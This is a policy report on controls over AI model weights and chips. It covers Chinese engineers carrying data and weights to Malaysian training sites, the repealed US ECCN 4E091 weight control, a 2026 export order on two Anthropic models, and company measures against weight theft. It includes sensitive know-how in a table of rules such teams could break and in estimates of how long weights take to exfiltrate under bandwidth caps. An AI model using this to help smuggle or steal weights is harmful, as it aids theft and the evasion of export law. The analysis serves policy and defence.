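China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. In August 2020, during the first US attempt to force a sale of TikTok, China added certain AI interfaces and personalised recommendation based on data analysis to the technologies that need a licence. Neither the December 2023 version nor the July 2025 amendments list model weights as such. The catalogue could cover a recommendation model, but the case that it covers a general language model is weaker.

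The technology also has to be exported in the legal sense, which means transferred through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A team that takes its own weights to a rented server abroad and brings them home has arguably not transferred them to anyone. This argument is weaker if a separate company abroad signs the lease and receives the files, as the Kuala Lumpur company may have done.

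The best evidence that Beijing does not generally apply these controls to model weights is that Chinese developers regularly publish them. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro online in November 2026, and officials would have little reason to stop an engineer from carrying the same file abroad. This reasoning does not apply to unpublished models, and China's Export Control Law lets the government place temporary controls on unlisted technology for up to two years.

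Beijing has shown that it will intervene when AI technology leaves China permanently. In January 2026, the Commerce Ministry began reviewing whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment. China blocked the deal that April. Manus was selling its whole business to an American company, whereas a team that trains in Malaysia brings its model back to China.

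### Limits on chip imports and staff travel

China has discouraged imports of some Nvidia chips that Washington would allow. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and that September, according to the Financial Times, it told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Beijing then approved large imports of the H200 in January 2026, so its policy varies by chip and over time. These limits do not affect a team that takes only storage drives abroad, but they give it another reason to go, since it can use Nvidia chips in Malaysia without Beijing's permission to import them.

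Restrictions on staff could affect such a team more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported around the beginning of March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Later that month, The Information reported that DeepSeek had limited some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding some of their passports. The four engineers flew to Malaysia the same month, apparently without difficulty. The official advice concerned the United States, and the engineers may not have been senior enough for anyone to object. The Financial Times reported that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country.

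### What a team with drives could break

| Rule | How a team could break it |
|---|---|
| China's data-export laws | By taking out important data, or enough personal information, without the required approval |
| China's customs ban on state secrets | By carrying secret material on a drive |
| China's technology-export catalogue | By taking a listed technology abroad without a licence, if using it on a rented server counts as an export |
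| China's travel restrictions | By travelling against official or company orders |
| Malaysia's chip permit rule | Only by moving chips as well as drives |
| Malaysian immigration and company law | By working without the right pass, or hiding who owns the local tenant |
| Singapore's fraud law | By lying to a supplier about who will use the servers |

There are no public reports of a government enforcing any of these rules against a team for flying data or weights to or from a training site. When reporters asked about the March 2025 trip, China's foreign ministry said that it requires Chinese companies to follow local law and opposes pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China. It did not object to the data leaving.

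### Who could stop a drive at each border

Chinese customs officers and the internet regulator have the power to stop a drive from leaving the country if its contents need approval. They have little reason to do so when the data is ordinary and will help produce a better Chinese model. They would have more reason if the drive held sensitive personal records, or the unpublished weights of a leading model that a foreign data-centre operator might copy.

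Malaysian customs officers can open the visitors' bags on arrival, but they have no evident legal ground to refuse entry to lawful training data, and the visitors are paying customers of a local industry. When the visitors leave, their drives hold model weights, which the chip permit rule does not cover. Malaysia's motive to intervene would be the risk that Washington could make chips harder to get if it thought the country was tolerating evasion. Unless someone has lied, Singapore is in a similar position when a team passes through.

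Chinese officers have ample power to inspect the drives when the team lands in Beijing, but they have good reason to let the weights in. The United States has the strongest motive to stop the transfer, but it has no officers at any of these borders.

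## Controls on model weights

From January 2025 to November 2026, US export regulations required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, but the government never enforced the requirement and has now deleted it. Protection of those weights depends mainly on the security of the companies that hold them, which does not affect a Chinese team flying home with its own model.

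### What the AI Diffusion Rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the list of items that can require an export licence. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

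The licence requirement applied to every country. BIS planned to approve most applications for 18 partner countries, such as Japan, Germany and Norway, and to refuse most others. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those 18 countries could use an exception if they met security conditions. The exception let them keep weights in most of the world, though not in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet.

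BIS was strict because a single leak could do lasting harm. A terrorist group that obtained a model's weights would have its full abilities permanently, could remove its safeguards more easily, and could pass copies to others. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

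Few of the Chinese training runs described so far would have reached that threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held H100s, they could do about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days, less than a twentieth of the threshold. By a rough estimate, pre-training Kimi K3.1 Pro took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a quarter of it. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips could pass the threshold in about 41 days.

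### Weights made abroad with American chips

BIS already had authority over foreign goods made with American technology. It extended that authority to weights by treating a data centre as a kind of factory, with controlled chips as a major component and the weights as the product. If a company trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Johor, US rules would cover the weights even if no American took part. Training the model further on other chips would not remove it from US control.

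On paper, a Chinese company with such a model would have needed a US licence to take the weights back to China, and BIS would normally have refused. The engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 would not have needed a licence even if their model had been large enough, because companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

BIS also gave cloud providers a new warning sign, which applied when they helped train a model covered by the entry and the customer had its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 partner countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, and then apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that took part in an unlicensed export could be accused of aiding and abetting it.

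BIS illustrated this warning with the example of an American cloud company training a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm. The subsidiary could receive the weights in the United States and then send them to its parent. The November 2026 rule on data centres does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States, so repealing the weights control removed one of the few rules aimed at this case.

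### Why BIS left out open weights

When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could use published models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products such as translation software.

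Under one of two further exemptions that followed from that decision, a company could add at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training to a published model without making the result subject to controls. That is about nine times the 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used earlier as a rough figure for reinforcement learning (RL) on a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A team that downloaded an open model in Malaysia and improved it there would therefore almost certainly have been exempt.

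BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since there was little reason to steal a model worse than one anyone could download. The control would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved, so a stronger open model from Moonshot or DeepSeek could have made some American closed models exempt.

### Repeal of the weights control

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind the Diffusion Rule. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the law firm Pillsbury explains that the text stayed in the regulations, and companies had to decide how much risk to take.

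BIS's rule of November 2026 removed ECCN 4E091, among other provisions, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS kept its authority over chips made abroad with American technology. The similar provision for weights applied only to models covered by ECCN 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

### What legal control remains

BIS can still require a licence by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation often has. BIS had used such letters to block chip sales to China before June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two AI models.

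On 12 June the department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

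The department relaxed the order two weeks later. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

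The legal basis for the order was doubtful. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But customers who use Claude receive its answers without seeing its weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter targeted the models themselves rather than their output. The department may have been restricting potential access, which BIS has said does not count as releasing technology. The essay also says the department probably did not rely on a list entry for weights, because the only suitable one came from the Diffusion Rule.

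A similar letter would probably have a stronger legal basis if it barred a company from sending the weights themselves abroad. BIS has long treated sending software to another country, or offering it for download there, as an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A weights file is much closer to downloaded software than a chatbot's answer is.

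Without such a letter, an American company could probably send unpublished weights to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. The EAR's general limits would still apply, including those on blacklisted customers, weapons and military intelligence. Trade-secret and computer-crime laws cover theft. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their hardware. None of these laws would normally stop a Chinese team from taking home a commercial model that it had trained itself.

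### How a company protects its weights

The simplest protection is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal them if given the chance. If 1,000 employees have access, there is a 63% chance that at least one would steal them. With 50 employees, the chance is about 5%. Keeping fewer copies also helps, because every machine that stores a copy has to be defended.

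A company can also require two people to approve any action that copies or moves the weights. A thief then has to recruit or deceive a colleague. This works less well if employees approve each other's requests without reading them, which is tempting when there are dozens a day.

Encryption at rest makes the weights on a stolen disk unreadable without the key. To protect weights in use, a company can set up confidential computing so that only approved software receives the key. This is particularly useful for a developer that runs its model in another company's data centre.

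A limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights. At a cap of 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), 1 terabyte (TB), or a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, takes

10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds

or about nine days. At 100 Mbit/s it takes 22 hours, and at 1 Mbit/s about three months. If the security team notices the transfer after 12 hours at 10 Mbit/s, the thief has about 5% of the file.

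Such a cap need not interfere much with a text service, because 10 Mbit/s can carry about 310,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token. A thief who could use only 1% of that capacity to avoid detection would need two and a half years to take 1 TB. Rounding the weights to 4 bits first would halve the time.

A tight bandwidth cap is much harder to maintain when training runs across several sites. A 13-gigabyte weight update would take nearly three hours at 10 Mbit/s. A company that spreads RL over several data centres therefore needs faster connections between them, which it must also protect.

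A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop people from copying weights onto portable drives. One of the 60 drives that the four engineers carried to Malaysia could probably hold the whole 1 TB, so a company has to control which storage devices people can connect and who can enter the building.

Finally, companies monitor their staff. They can record who opens the weights, look for unusual copying and check the backgrounds of people with access. Too much monitoring can slow research and drive good people away. Because the field recruits worldwide, suspicion based on nationality would fall on many honest researchers.

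### RAND's security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the best-known scale for this kind of security in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Their five levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers:

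| Security level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and many insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

A company needs strong security in every area to reach SL5, because a capable state can attack the weakest one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists these areas as cyber and physical security, protection against insiders, and a trustworthy supply chain. The first version of an SL5 standard focuses on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings and buying suitable hardware. A company that waits until its models are dangerous enough to need SL5 would therefore start too late.

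In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the approach from weights to research know-how. It identifies 44 ways to attack this knowledge and proposes five levels of protection. RAND considers know-how far harder to contain than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few guarded machines, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Limits on outgoing data cannot stop an employee from giving away a valuable training method in a short conversation.

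### What AI companies have said about their security

Anthropic announced stricter protection for its weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, limits on which programs could run on staff computers, and preliminary limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that targeted Anthropic specifically.

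OpenAI also tightened its security that year. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company kept some of its technology on computers isolated from the internet, required fingerprint checks to enter some rooms, and blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them. The company also limited which employees could know about its most sensitive projects.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its plans for protecting model weights. Its 2025 safety framework recommended stronger protection for models that could greatly speed up AI research than for models that reached its other warning thresholds. The framework covered future models as well as current ones, so it does not show which level the company had reached.

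These descriptions all date from 2025, and the companies have probably changed their measures since. Outsiders also have few ways to check the descriptions. A company can truthfully say that two people must approve access to its weights without saying how many employees can give that approval or how often they refuse it.

### Thefts by insiders

In the best documented theft of AI secrets by an employee, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in 2022. During that time, he worked with Chinese technology companies and founded one of his own. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

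Ding's files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him down, because 1,000 of the files would take only about 13 minutes to send at 10 Mbit/s if they averaged a megabyte each. The relevant protection was monitoring, and Google did not discover the copying until late 2023.

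Other cases have involved secrets rather than weights. In August 2025 the American developer xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 but had not reached the systems where the company kept its models.

Some unpublished weights have leaked. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama models with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the files online. In January 2024 someone at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked an early version of a Mistral model. Both leaks came through people outside the developers who had authorised access, so security inside the developers' offices would not have prevented them.

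No one appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a leading closed American model. A theft could still have gone unreported, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. A company that did notice might choose not to disclose it.

### Which controls work on which weights

The controls have very different effects on weights that a Chinese team trained itself, weights that a developer has published and weights that a developer keeps closed.

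| Control | Chinese team's own weights | Published weights | Another developer's closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (repealed) | Covered large unpublished models made with controlled chips | Exempt | Limited lawful exports |
| A BIS letter to one company | Unlikely to influence a Chinese developer | No use after publication | Can limit lawful exports |
| Company security | Protects the team's file from thieves, but not from the team | No use after publication | Main protection against theft |
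| Trade-secret law | No theft to punish | No secret left to steal | Punishes thieves within reach of the police |
| Limits on chips and data centres | Can prevent or shrink the training run | Limit further training and large-scale use | Limit how widely a thief can use the model |

Only limits on chips and data centres do much to keep a Chinese team from obtaining weights it trains itself, and they have to work before training finishes. After that, the team can normally copy the weights legally and has no reason to restrict its own access.

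With closed weights, by contrast, the concern is theft. Export licences do not stop thieves, who will not apply for one. Chip limits come too late to prevent a theft, and they still leave a thief many ways to use the model. A state that stole a model the size of Kimi K3 could easily find the 64 or so H20s needed to run it, although it would need thousands more to offer the model to the public.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A US limit on publishing weights would apply mainly to American developers. Moonshot could keep releasing its models from Beijing, and American companies might use those instead.

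### Whether to control weights again

The case for a new control on weights is strongest for closed American models. Developers may want to store their models in overseas data centres to serve foreign customers, and a licence could require good security at each site. The Diffusion Rule attached security conditions of this kind to its exception. Without such a requirement, a company under pressure to expand might accept a less secure site than it would use at home.

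A published rule would also be more predictable than another letter like the one Anthropic received. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted shortly afterwards that the government had not made the order public. If the rule set a clear threshold, a company could find out before launch whether its model needed a licence.

Critics object to licensing itself. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the government for using export controls to withdraw a model three days after launch, based on third-party claims. It also notes that a presidential order two weeks earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing for leading models. Even under a better-written rule that avoided the surprise, companies could lose weeks waiting for approval while foreign competitors released their own models.

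Free speech could be another obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech. In 2000 a US appeals court ruled that the constitution protects the source code of encryption software because programmers use code to exchange ideas. People don't read model weights for that purpose, so the comparison may not hold. The problem would be greater for a rule against publishing weights than for one on transferring weights that are kept secret.

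Deciding which models to cover would also be difficult. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for ability and acknowledged that better measures might appear. Efficient designs have since made the old threshold look too high. Kimi K3.1 Pro's estimated training compute, for example, is less than a quarter of it. Lowering the threshold would cover more models, including some no better than those a customer could download. Testing each model's abilities would be more accurate but slower, and the developer and the government could disagree about the results.

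A new control on model weights would add very little to the existing limits on Chinese teams training abroad. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre can supply them with 758 H100s without a licence, and those chips would need about 12 years to do 10²⁶ operations. If the US government knew about a larger run, it could act against the data centre during the training, and otherwise it would have no reason to look for the weights on an engineer's drive. The main exception is a Chinese company that trains in an American data centre, a case that the rule appears to miss and a control on weights would cover.

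Better security would protect closed models from theft whatever Congress or BIS decides about licences. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and warns that AI models will increasingly help less well-resourced attackers too. The government could contribute its knowledge of foreign spies and pay for research that no single company would fund. But SL5 would be expensive, and the Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges that companies must stay productive and competitive while they work towards it. Researchers who need approval every time they access a model will run fewer experiments, so companies are unlikely to adopt such strict security on their own if their rivals don't.
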